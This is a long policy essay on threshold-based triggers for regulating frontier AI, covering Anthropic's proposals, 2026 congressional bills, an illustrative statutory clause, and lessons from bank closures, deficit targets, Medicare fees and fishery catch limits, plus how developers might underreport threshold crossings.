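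Acting this way is fast. The order came about two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, when Congress had only just seen a discussion draft. But a 30-day review delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one. While the tests stay secret, a developer cannot know in advance which ability would delay its model, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are treating rival companies alike. An if-then rule is supposed to prevent these problems by making everyone commit to the condition before they know whose model will meet it.

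### Anthropic's framework and the bill that followed

In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) asked for a law that would first require disclosure and outside evaluation and could later impose restrictions. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall, and suggests a capability threshold might eventually be better.

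Covered developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes any of the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, a report with each major model, and an overall risk report every six months, or more often if progress speeds up. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would have access to their best models and unredacted reports and would publish a review.

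Anthropic is much less definite about what happens if the evaluator finds a problem. It offers a menu of options, the most important of which would let an agency act on any of four violations:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with safeguards.

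The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

Three of these violations are about procedure, and they may be the most useful. "No report, no new model" is an if-then rule that an ordinary official can apply by checking whether a report has been filed. Only the fourth concerns danger, and Anthropic suggests several ways to limit how the agency could use it. The agency might have to go to court for any remedy, or it might be allowed to act immediately in an emergency, but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it. It might also have to rely on the listed violations rather than its own view of the risk.

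That last limit protects developers from officials who dislike them. But if the developer and its evaluator both conclude that the risk is acceptable, the agency can't act, even with good evidence that they are wrong. In effect, the evaluator decides whether the rules tighten, so its independence matters a great deal.

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing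 their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework.

The match is not very close. In June, a "significant" risk was enough, and automated research was on the list of dangers. The word "imminent" matters a lot for a capability threshold. In the earlier biological example, a model past the threshold added 0.3 percentage points a year to the chance of a $1 trillion outbreak. That is a thousand times the draft's damage figure, but a government lawyer would struggle to persuade a judge that a 1-in-300 chance over a year is imminent.

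In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before the House and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had asked Congress not to do that until it had enacted federal rules at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework.

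### A wait before AI improves AI

Amodei's essay of 30 November asked for more than the October draft did. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get there first. But he wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", and proposes five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, sets them out:

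- developers assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and not only at release;
- the government or licensed third parties test models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases;
- outside evaluators work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do;
- a company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one;
- capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up.

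The last of these is a full if-then restriction, and it applies to training, which Anthropic's June framework did not restrict. The waiting period is a newer idea, and Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law. Anthropic has begun with its own 14-day period, during which it may use a new frontier model for safety and security work but not for research on making future models more capable.

Most triggers require someone to show that a model is dangerous, or might be. The waiting period could be close to self-executing, because it requires only a comparison between the new model and the old one and ends automatically when the time is up.

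A little algebra shows how much it would slow a company down. Suppose the next model takes a fixed amount of research, and the newest model makes that research s times as fast as its predecessor did. During a wait of w days, the company carries on with the old model. The wait then delays the next model by

w × (1 − 1/s) days.

| How much faster research goes with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
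|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule imposes very little burden if AI is not contributing much to AI research, and more as its contribution grows. It therefore tightens as the danger it addresses increases, without anyone having to measure that danger. This makes it a good compromise between people who expect AI to start improving itself soon and people who don't, since the sceptics should expect almost no burden.

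The table also shows that the delay per model never exceeds the wait itself, however fast research becomes. If each new model would otherwise arrive three months after the last, a delay of up to 90 days could halve the pace, but it could not stop a company from fully automating its research.

"Significantly more capable" is also hard to define. If the law set the line at a 20 percent gain on some index, a company could make four models in a row, each 15 percent better than the one before, and end up 75 percent ahead without waiting. The law would have to require that each model be compared with the last one that completed the waiting period. Someone would also have to check that staff weren't using the new model for capabilities research, which is hard without evaluators inside the company.

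Parekh reports that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model from November until at least January, moved over 100 technical staff to safety and security, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, which is an accurate description after the events of February.

People who favor holding back American models have to answer the worry about China. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal. This is true, but the Chinese companies would slow less unless they relied on the American ones for all their progress.

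### The bills in Congress

The first of the bills began with Jay Obernolte, a House Republican who wanted to override state AI laws and needed a Democrat to join him. Lori Trahan agreed after months of negotiation, according to LawAI, a think tank on AI law. She wrote that the hacking abilities of a single model, Mythos, had motivated her. That fits the wait-for-evidence view's prediction of what prompts legislators to act, though the result in June was only a discussion draft.

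This draft, the Great American AI Act, ran to 269 pages. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The draft also included a voluntary federal programme for testing models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it.

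On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* called that pace fast for Congress on any subject.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers that have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish and follow a framework. It must set out the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they use the results to decide on release and internal use. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending are also assessed by private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department.

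The developer picks the threshold, as under SB 53, and can change it if it publishes a justification within 30 days. The licensed verifiers add a second opinion by judging whether a company has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under this loose definition, a developer could defend a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion and the developer could easily claim that a leading model will bring $20 billion in benefits.

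The bill's process for staying up to date also has a flaw. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, must set the compute threshold at the level that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, taking better algorithms into account. But the bill lets this official only raise the threshold. If efficiency improves as fast as Epoch AI guessed, the threshold should fall a hundredfold by the first review, due after two years, and lowering it would require a new vote.

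Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, who is not formally on the new version. Hashim and colleagues compare this version with two newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. That is a big change since September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a power to block models with an override of state laws. That draft also had a "duty of care", which would require companies to behave responsibly in general instead of meeting a particular threshold.

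| Proposal | What brings the strict duty into force | Who decides | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | One of four listed violations, including an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk | Evaluator, then an agency, possibly through a court | Fines; no further deployments until fixed; in extreme cases, limits on models in use |
| Amodei's November principles | A significantly more capable model; capability growth that outruns safety and security | Government or licensed testers | Wait of 60 to 90 days before using it on the next model; no training or deployment past a threshold |
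| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model, with no binding federal safety standard | Commerce Department, relying on private verifiers | Evaluation; the government can block the model |
| MONITOR Act | An advanced model ready for release | Government, relying on private verifiers | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger | Commerce Department, with its own evaluators inside companies | No release; possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

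Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, shifts the burden of proof furthest by requiring a licence for release. Under a rule that only lets officials block dangerous models, a developer can release a model while the agency is busy or undecided, whereas under a licence rule the developer must wait for approval. This default will settle many cases involving threats such as biological weapons, where tests are often inconclusive. But a slow agency would also hold back harmless models, and a developer whose rivals already have licences may be waiting on an official with no particular reason to hurry.

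The SAFE AI Act draft comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally and before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require meaningful human oversight and make companies state and keep to limits on the inputs to development or "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". That would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

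According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would give the government an emergency power to stop a model that posed a "serious and immediate danger". This power would start almost at once, but most of the bill's other provisions would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call that delay the bill's biggest problem.

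Another plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies and national laboratories write a common scale of AI hazards, similar to the scales for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle pathogens. Every company with a model at a given level would have to use the same safeguards. The plan is the closest government equivalent to Anthropic's old AI Safety Levels.

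None of these bills is law, and unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the next Congress passed them all on 1 March 2027, the official in charge of the FRONTIER Act would have to issue the first regulations by the end of August 2027 under the July text, and developers' frameworks would be due in March 2028. Anthropic's independent evaluators would start work by September 2027, and most of the SAFE AI Act would apply from September 2028.

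### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

The triggers described so far all tighten a rule when AI becomes more dangerous, but a trigger can also bring a rule into force when AI becomes more useful. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier propose "automatability triggers", which delay a duty until AI systems can do most of the work of complying with it.

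Much of the cost of regulation comes from writing reports, checking records and monitoring systems, and AI is getting better at all of these. A legislature could therefore pass a demanding rule now that takes effect only once an agency finds that AI can do this work reliably for a stated price or less. Suppose compliance would cost a company $10 million a year in staff time, and the rule starts when AI can do the work for $1 million. If AI could do it for $9 million today and that price fell by two-thirds each year, the rule would start in two years. If the price stayed above $1 million, the rule would never take effect.

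This addresses one of Amodei's complaints, that requirements written too early create a lot of pointless work for companies. It also suits people who worry about small developers, which have fewer lawyers. But it is the wrong trigger for the duties that matter most. The main burden of holding back a model is the lost time and revenue, which automating paperwork doesn't reduce, and a model could become dangerous before AI can reliably handle compliance work. It would also be uncomfortable to have an AI system produce the evidence that its own developer is complying.

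A fixed backstop date would solve the timing problem. The European Commission proposed a similar backstop in November 2025 for the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. The rules would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that the supporting standards were ready, and no later than a final date in 2027 or 2028. A legislature could also make a duty start when AI can do the compliance work cheaply or when a model reaches a dangerous capability, whichever comes first.

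### Capture, arbitrary power and undefined terms

The companies with the most to lose have strongly influenced these proposals. Scientific American reported that some sceptics see Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI as a business strategy that draws regulators' attention while the company races ahead. The usual worry is that big companies will ask for rules that only they can afford to follow, but the revenue and spending thresholds in the 2026 proposals make that less likely because they spare small competitors. The October draft suggests a different kind of regulatory capture, in which a company helps write a trigger that its own models will rarely meet.

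The obvious remedy is for the government to write the standards. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Senate leaders for this in a letter signed by many advocacy groups. They argued that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The revised FRONTIER Act would not satisfy them, but the SAFE AI Act probably would. Companies would still lobby, but a regulator who weakens a published threshold has to do it publicly and for every company at once, which is harder than quietly interpreting a vague one.

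Officials with the power to stop a model could use it against companies they dislike or to favor those they like. Anthropic's framework would require an agency to hold all models of equivalent ability to the same standards and would give developers a fast appeal. These protections are sensible, and a fixed condition adds to them because a company can point to a rival's similar model that was allowed. People who fear arbitrary power have more reason to object to secret tests than to a published threshold. The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act deserves more suspicion, since "serious and immediate danger" leaves a good deal to the official's judgement. An expiry date and a quick court review would limit the damage from a bad decision.

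The objection that nobody can define the terms yet is harder to answer. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he said that writing perfect rules "and freezing them in place won't work", and that accountable verifiers would do better. He is partly right, because "meaningful human oversight" and "significantly more capable" do not yet have agreed tests, and a legislature that tried to write them would probably get them wrong. But verifiers need a definition of failure as much as agencies do, and the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits with catastrophic risks hardly provides one.

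The tariff cases suggest a better reply. Comparing production costs in two countries was also messy in the 1920s, and Congress left the details to the President and an expert commission, within a fixed range. An AI law could likewise fix the kind of ability, the kind of safeguard and the limits of the agency's discretion, and let experts write and revise the tests. But the experts might never write them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that one proposed federal gate would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It suggested that with only about five frontier labs, the government might do better to run the assessments itself than to wait for a private industry of assessors to appear. The law also needs a default rule that applies if the agency fails to act.

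### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration, written to show how the parts fit together. It is not taken from any bill.

> This section applies to any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and to any other model that the Agency names because of its test results or number of users. The developer shall have a covered model tested for the capabilities in the Schedule before first using it internally, and every 90 days afterwards. If a test finds a scheduled capability, or if the developer cannot show that the model lacks it, then from that moment the developer shall not release the model, or use it for anything except safety work, until a licensed evaluator certifies that the scheduled safeguards are working. The Agency may suspend this restriction once per model, for no more than 60 days, by a published order with reasons. If the Agency has not published the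 Schedule within 180 days of enactment, the strictest thresholds and safeguards in any covered developer's framework on the date of enactment shall serve as the Schedule.

The coverage line will miss small models that become dangerous through distillation unless the Agency notices them, and with a few dozen staff it may not. The 90-day interval is tolerable at today's pace, but if effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, a developer's newest model will have about 2.6 times the effective compute of the one it tested 90 days earlier. The law could shorten the interval when progress speeds up, but this would give evaluators more work.

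The condition puts the burden of proof on the developer. As with the biology quizzes, the Agency would have to keep finding harder tests or accept that the duty had become universal.

The duty applies without any official decision, so it doesn't depend on anyone in the Agency having the courage to impose it. But the evaluator comes under pressure instead, because its certificate may be worth billions of dollars to the company that needs it. Amodei's objection to requirements written before anyone has seen the model also applies to the list of safeguards.

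If the law uses the strictest company thresholds as a default, developers have a reason to want the Agency to finish its work. They also have a reason to weaken their own frameworks while the legislature is considering the bill, so the law should probably use the frameworks as they stood on the day the bill was introduced. The default also can't include a threshold that is missing from every company's framework.

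The clause includes a waiver because legislatures tend to repeal a rule with no exceptions in a hurry once it blocks something important, such as a model that a hospital network or the military badly needs. But the safeguards may not be ready within sixty days, and the developer will then ask the legislature for more time, with customers already depending on the model. A developer might also retrain the model slightly, rename it and apply for a second waiver, so the clause would have to define when two models count as the same one.

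## What automatic triggers have done in banking, public budgets and fisheries

For decades, American law has included rules that take effect automatically when measured conditions are met. Regulators applied one such rule to 569 banks in under five years, while Congress overrode a different rule 17 times before repealing it. The outcomes differed partly because of the quality of the measurements, but more because of who stood to lose from each rule.

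### Bank closures

After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics blamed federal regulators for acting too slowly against failing banks. Congress responded in 1991 with rules for "prompt corrective action". The rules depend on a bank's capital, roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything.

A bank becomes "undercapitalised" when its capital falls below 8 percent of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more, or when it fails either of two related ratios. It must then produce a plan to restore its capital. Restrictions get stricter below 6 percent. Once tangible equity, a narrower measure of capital, falls to 2 percent of total assets, regulators generally must close the bank within 90 days.

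The rules had their first serious test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). Of the 569 banks that became undercapitalised between January 2006 and September 2010, 270 had failed by the end of that period, 223 were still in trouble, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, and 30 had recovered.

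All 270 failures cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the rules, and the median loss for those was 29.1 percent. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that the rules were associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, a difference that could have been due to chance.

That comparison is slightly biased against the rules because it includes only banks that failed. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs the fund, told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid the trigger, but nobody knows how many failures this prevented.

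Still, the trigger was late. Borrowers stop paying before a bank's capital shows the loss. At the end of 2007, troubled loans made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1 percent at similar banks that survived. Between inspections, regulators relied largely on figures the banks themselves reported each quarter. Of the 270 banks, 108 had already fallen past the first category when the rules first applied to them, and nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

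Regulators usually knew about the trouble much earlier. GAO examined 252 of the failed banks and found that more than 80 percent had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, with a median of 631 days between listing and failure. But of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action outside these rules until their last 180 days. Regulators often waited even though they had the warnings and the power to act. This is good evidence for making a response compulsory, and a reason to worry about letting an AI agency decide whether to respond to a bad test result.

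GAO had anticipated this problem before the 1991 law passed. In its testimony *Bank Supervision*, GAO judged that regulators should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases, and it asked for tripwires tied to specific unsafe practices. Congress instead made capital the compulsory trigger and let regulators choose whether to act on bad practices, a power they seldom used. In 2011, GAO again recommended that regulators consider earlier triggers, but warned that these would catch more healthy banks. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, concluded that regulators had applied the rules properly but that relying on capital limited what they could achieve.

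The rules helped officials close banks. Regulators told GAO that state officials often came under heavy pressure to spare a failing bank, and that the law gave them the authority and a procedure to resist that pressure. But regulators used emergency powers to help some of the largest banks, because they feared that a failure would damage the whole banking system.

### Deficit targets

Congress has been less willing to let a trigger restrain its own decisions. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985 set maximum federal deficits that fell from $171.9 billion in fiscal year 1986 to zero in 1991. From 1987, if the forecast deficit was more than $10 billion over the target, the President had to order spending cuts large enough to remove the whole excess. Half the cuts would come from defence and half from other programmes, although Social Security, Medicaid and many others were exempt.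 According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), Senator Phil Gramm later said the aim was to frighten politicians into a compromise, never to make the cuts.

The law made the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, responsible for triggering the cuts. The President's budget office and its counterpart in Congress would each forecast the deficit. The Comptroller General would review their figures and decide on the cuts, which the President then had to order. A congressman who had voted against the law sued within hours of its signing.

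In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down this procedure by seven votes to two, because Congress could remove the Comptroller General for reasons as broad as "inefficiency" and so kept control over how the law was carried out. Although the law called the cuts automatic, the Comptroller General had to use judgement in weighing the forecasts, and the Court treated this as executive work. An evaluator deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold would need to use much more judgement.

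Under the law's fallback, Congress had to vote on the cuts, so they were no longer automatic. In 1987, Congress passed a law giving the director of the President's budget office the power to trigger them. This solved the constitutional problem, but it made the administration responsible for the official forecast while also requiring it to propose a budget within the deficit target. The 1987 law also raised the 1988 target from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed a balanced budget by two years.

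Politicians also learned to meet the targets on paper. The law relied on a single deficit forecast each August, so the government could improve the figure by delaying a payment or selling an asset. By October 1989, one of the law's own sponsors, Senator Ernest Hollings, had complained to the Los Angeles Times (1989) that politicians were using it "as a shield to hide behind". The deficit for fiscal year 1990 was $220 billion, against a target of $100 billion.

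| Fiscal year | Cuts the law called for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $11.7 billion | Took effect in full |
| 1988 | $20.0 billion | A budget agreement replaced them after two months |
| 1990 | $16.1 billion | Congress reduced them to about $4.6 billion |
| 1991 | $83.4 billion | Congress replaced the system |

Keith (2004) calculated in *Budget Sequesters* that the deficit exceeded its target by an average of about $60 billion in the first three of these years. The 1991 cuts would have reduced funding for every non-exempt programme by about a third. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead negotiated a package to save nearly $500 billion over five years.

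Reischauer (1991), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Congress that "when targets become too tough to meet, the targets get raised". But he also thought the deficit would have been worse without the law, because the threat of huge automatic cuts had helped keep the negotiators at the table from May to September.

The replacement, the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. Congress could control these decisions, whereas a deficit depends partly on the economy, so lawmakers can miss a deficit target without having done anything. By Keith's account, the law triggered cuts only twice, both for fiscal year 1991. One followed a drafting error, which Congress corrected, and the other took $13 from every million dollars in domestic accounts. Congress mostly stayed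 within the limits, but it passed special laws to avoid cuts for 2000 to 2002, and in December 2002 it erased the overruns that would have triggered further cuts.

### Doctors' fees

Medicare, the federal health programme for older Americans, had a trigger that was harder to fudge. A 1997 law set a target for the programme's spending on doctors. If spending went over the target, a formula cut doctors' fees in later years until the government had recovered the excess.

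Medicare's formula for physician fees cut them by 4.8 percent in 2002, and Congress never allowed another cut. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) lists 17 laws that overrode the formula between 2003 and April 2014, five of which were needed to get through 2010.

Each override made the next one more likely. The formula limited any single year's cut to 7 percent, but from 2006 the overriding laws provided that, once they expired, fees would drop to where they would have been without the override. Suppose the formula called for a 5 percent cut every year. After five years of postponement, the cut due would be

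1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> = 23 percent.

The real figure reached 27.4 percent in January 2012. No Congress was going to cut doctors' pay by a quarter overnight.

Repeal was hard too, because official forecasts had to assume that the cuts would happen, so cancelling them looked like new spending. In July 2012, the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of freezing fees for ten years at $273 billion. By the following February, slower growth in medical spending had halved the estimate. In 2015, Congress replaced the formula with fixed annual changes written into law, according to the American Medical Association's *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR*. By then it had spent nearly $170 billion on temporary patches, according to the House Ways and Means Committee Democrats' *Repealing and Replacing the SGR* (2015).

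### Catch limits

Fisheries managers use harvest control rules, which set in advance how far fishing must fall as a stock of fish shrinks. *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries* describes the "40–10" rule, which the council that manages fishing off the US Pacific coast has accepted. While a stock is above 40 percent of the size it would have without fishing, boats may take the share of it that gives the largest sustainable catch. Below 10 percent, they may take nothing. In between, the permitted share rises from zero to the full amount. If it rises in a straight line, then for a stock at B percent of its unfished size the rule allows

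(B − 10) ÷ 30

of the full share. A stock at 25 percent gets half the full share. Because there are also fewer fish, the catch is only 31 percent of what it would be at the 40 percent level.

*Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* (Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn, 2013) compared stocks of bottom-dwelling fish with and without these rules off Alaska, British Columbia and the US West Coast. The rules made little difference to the average fishing rate, which was about 42 percent of the target with a rule and 41 percent without one, after accounting for other differences between the stocks. But the study's measure of how far fishing overshot its target was about a fifth lower for stocks with a rule, which suggests that the rules prevented some of the bad years.

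The effect was small partly because managers in all three regions survey their fish and set annual catch limits for nearly every stock, and boats rarely exceed those limits. The study therefore compared automatic rules with fairly competent discretion, which GAO did not find among bank regulators. The study was also observational, and the regions differ in many ways. Alaska had used harvest control rules for decades and had no overfished stocks in this group. The West Coast generally adopted them later, when some stocks were already depleted, and eventually had eight classified as overfished.

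The worldwide evidence is more favorable. Melnychuk, Kurota and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying management actions that promote sustainable fisheries*, studied the management histories of 288 fisheries and found that harvest control rules helped reduce overfishing and rebuild stocks. Formal rebuilding plans for depleted stocks helped more.

### Why some triggers held

Congress overrode the Medicare formula even though its trigger was a precise measure, the amount of money the government itself had paid out. Fishery managers have kept to their rules fairly well, although fish stocks are much harder to count.

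Part of the reason may be that a small error changes the outcome much more under some rules than others. Under the 40–10 rule, an estimate of 39 percent instead of 40 reduces the catch by about 6 percent, which is hardly worth disputing. Under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, a forecast $9.9 billion over the target required no cuts, while one $10.1 billion over required cuts of $10.1 billion. That gave forecasters a strong reason to shade their numbers. A rule that bans a model's release above some test score has the same fault. People would be less tempted to dispute the score if the restrictions increased in steps, say from extra monitoring to vetted users only and then to no release.

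It also matters whether the people a rule restricts can change it. Banks and fishing crews have to lobby someone else to change their limits, but Congress could rewrite its own deficit targets whenever they became hard to meet, much as Anthropic could rewrite its scaling policy.

People who stood to lose from a trigger seem to have been protected when many others would have suffered with them. The Medicare cuts would have hit doctors in every congressional district on the same day, with patients worried about losing their doctors. The largest banks were protected in the same way. Most of the banks that regulators closed were small, with median assets of $263 million among the 270, and each had its own crisis. Regulators closed them even though their owners could lose everything, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a few people with a lot to lose resist hardest.

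Frontier developers are more like the largest banks, because there are only a handful of them and many businesses depend on their models. Their position is weaker than the banks' in one respect, because a capability threshold would usually stop one company first, and its rivals would be happy to take its customers. But rivals that expected to reach the threshold a few months later might prefer to help that company get the rule suspended.

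The Medicare overrides also show how easily one temporary waiver, such as the 60-day one in the model clause, can lead to another. To reduce pressure for a second waiver, the law should probably bar the developer from taking on new customers or training a successor while the first is in effect.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

There are long records of bank capital, federal deficits and fish stocks. GAO tested its warning signs against 295 bank failures and estimated that a large rise in troubled loans (one standard deviation) increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8 percent to 7.8 percent. Nobody can make that calculation for a model's score on a virology test, because there have been no AI-assisted pandemics to compare it with. Mehta, who would copy bank buffers for AI, points out that the risk weights in bank rules are also only estimates, but regulators can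 check them against decades of loan losses.

In banking and fisheries, restrictions end when the measure that triggered them improves. A bank can raise more capital, and five of the stocks in the 2013 fisheries study had recovered to near their targets after a rebuilding plan. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon will not lose that ability over time, so the restriction has to last until someone builds adequate safeguards. That makes it more expensive than a temporary fishing ban, so developers will fight it harder. Regulators would also have less chance to learn from repetition, because each dangerous capability first appears only once.

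Finally, a late trigger does less damage in banking than it would in AI. The insurance fund had a deficit of more than $20 billion at the end of 2009, but its purpose was to cover insured depositors' losses when a bank failed. There is no equivalent for the victims of an engineered pandemic, so an AI trigger as late as the bank one would be much harder to defend.

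## Enforcing a trigger when developers test their own models

American bank regulators relied on figures the banks reported themselves, but the law told banks what to count, and inspectors could check the books. An AI developer has much more control over the evidence. It chooses the tests, knows the results before anyone else, and faces delays, extra safeguards or lost customers if they show that its model has reached the trigger.

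A developer doesn't have to lie to keep a crossed threshold out of its reports. It can skip a test, put little effort into one, interpret an unclear result in its own favor, redefine the threshold, or use the model only inside the company. Most real examples come from Anthropic, because it publishes long risk reports and lets outsiders check them. Companies that publish less may do worse without anyone knowing.

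### How a crossing can go unreported

If nobody runs a good test, there is no positive result to report. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were scoring so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests were no longer very informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company had instead based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic may not have had a better test ready, but a company that wants a low risk rating has little reason to hurry to build one.

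Safeguards can go unchecked too. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report disclosed a gap in the company's misuse classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic then raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It volunteered this information, but a less candid company could have fixed the gap without disclosing it.

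A test done with little effort is harder to spot than a missing one, because the report still contains a score. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of a regulated AI company, describes federal testers who use better tools than the company did and get further on hacking tasks. They find that the model is past a threshold the company had placed it just below. In the same scenario, an examiner who works at the company notices that an evaluation that used to take six weeks now takes two. An outsider who reads only the final report would probably miss that.

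The best real example of a generous reading concerns Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which depends on whether AI has doubled the speed of progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a confidential version of the report, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

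Anthropic's public statement was true of its central estimate, but it hid how close the judgment was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR's later analysis of benchmark scores put the speed-up at about 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. With a range that wide, a company can honestly conclude that its models are above or below the threshold, and it has a strong reason to conclude that they are below it.

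The dispute continued in November. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra could be wrong, because the threshold depends on how today's pace compares with the fastest earlier one, and METR warned that a slow stretch before late 2025 might exaggerate the speed-up. Still, a threshold does not work if well-informed people cannot agree whether a company has crossed it.

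METR (2026) also found a small error in Anthropic's favor when it reviewed the February risk report. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and because the survey covered only 16 people, that answer was 6 percent of the sample. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, although other evidence persuaded METR that the claim was correct. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version after the review. The outside check therefore improved the report, but until the revision the public had only the poorly supported version.

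A company can also change the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to do this, or find some other way to ignore the result, when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless. He also expects them to act on a model that is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. Each decision may be good judgement, but this leaves the company to decide what seems harmless.

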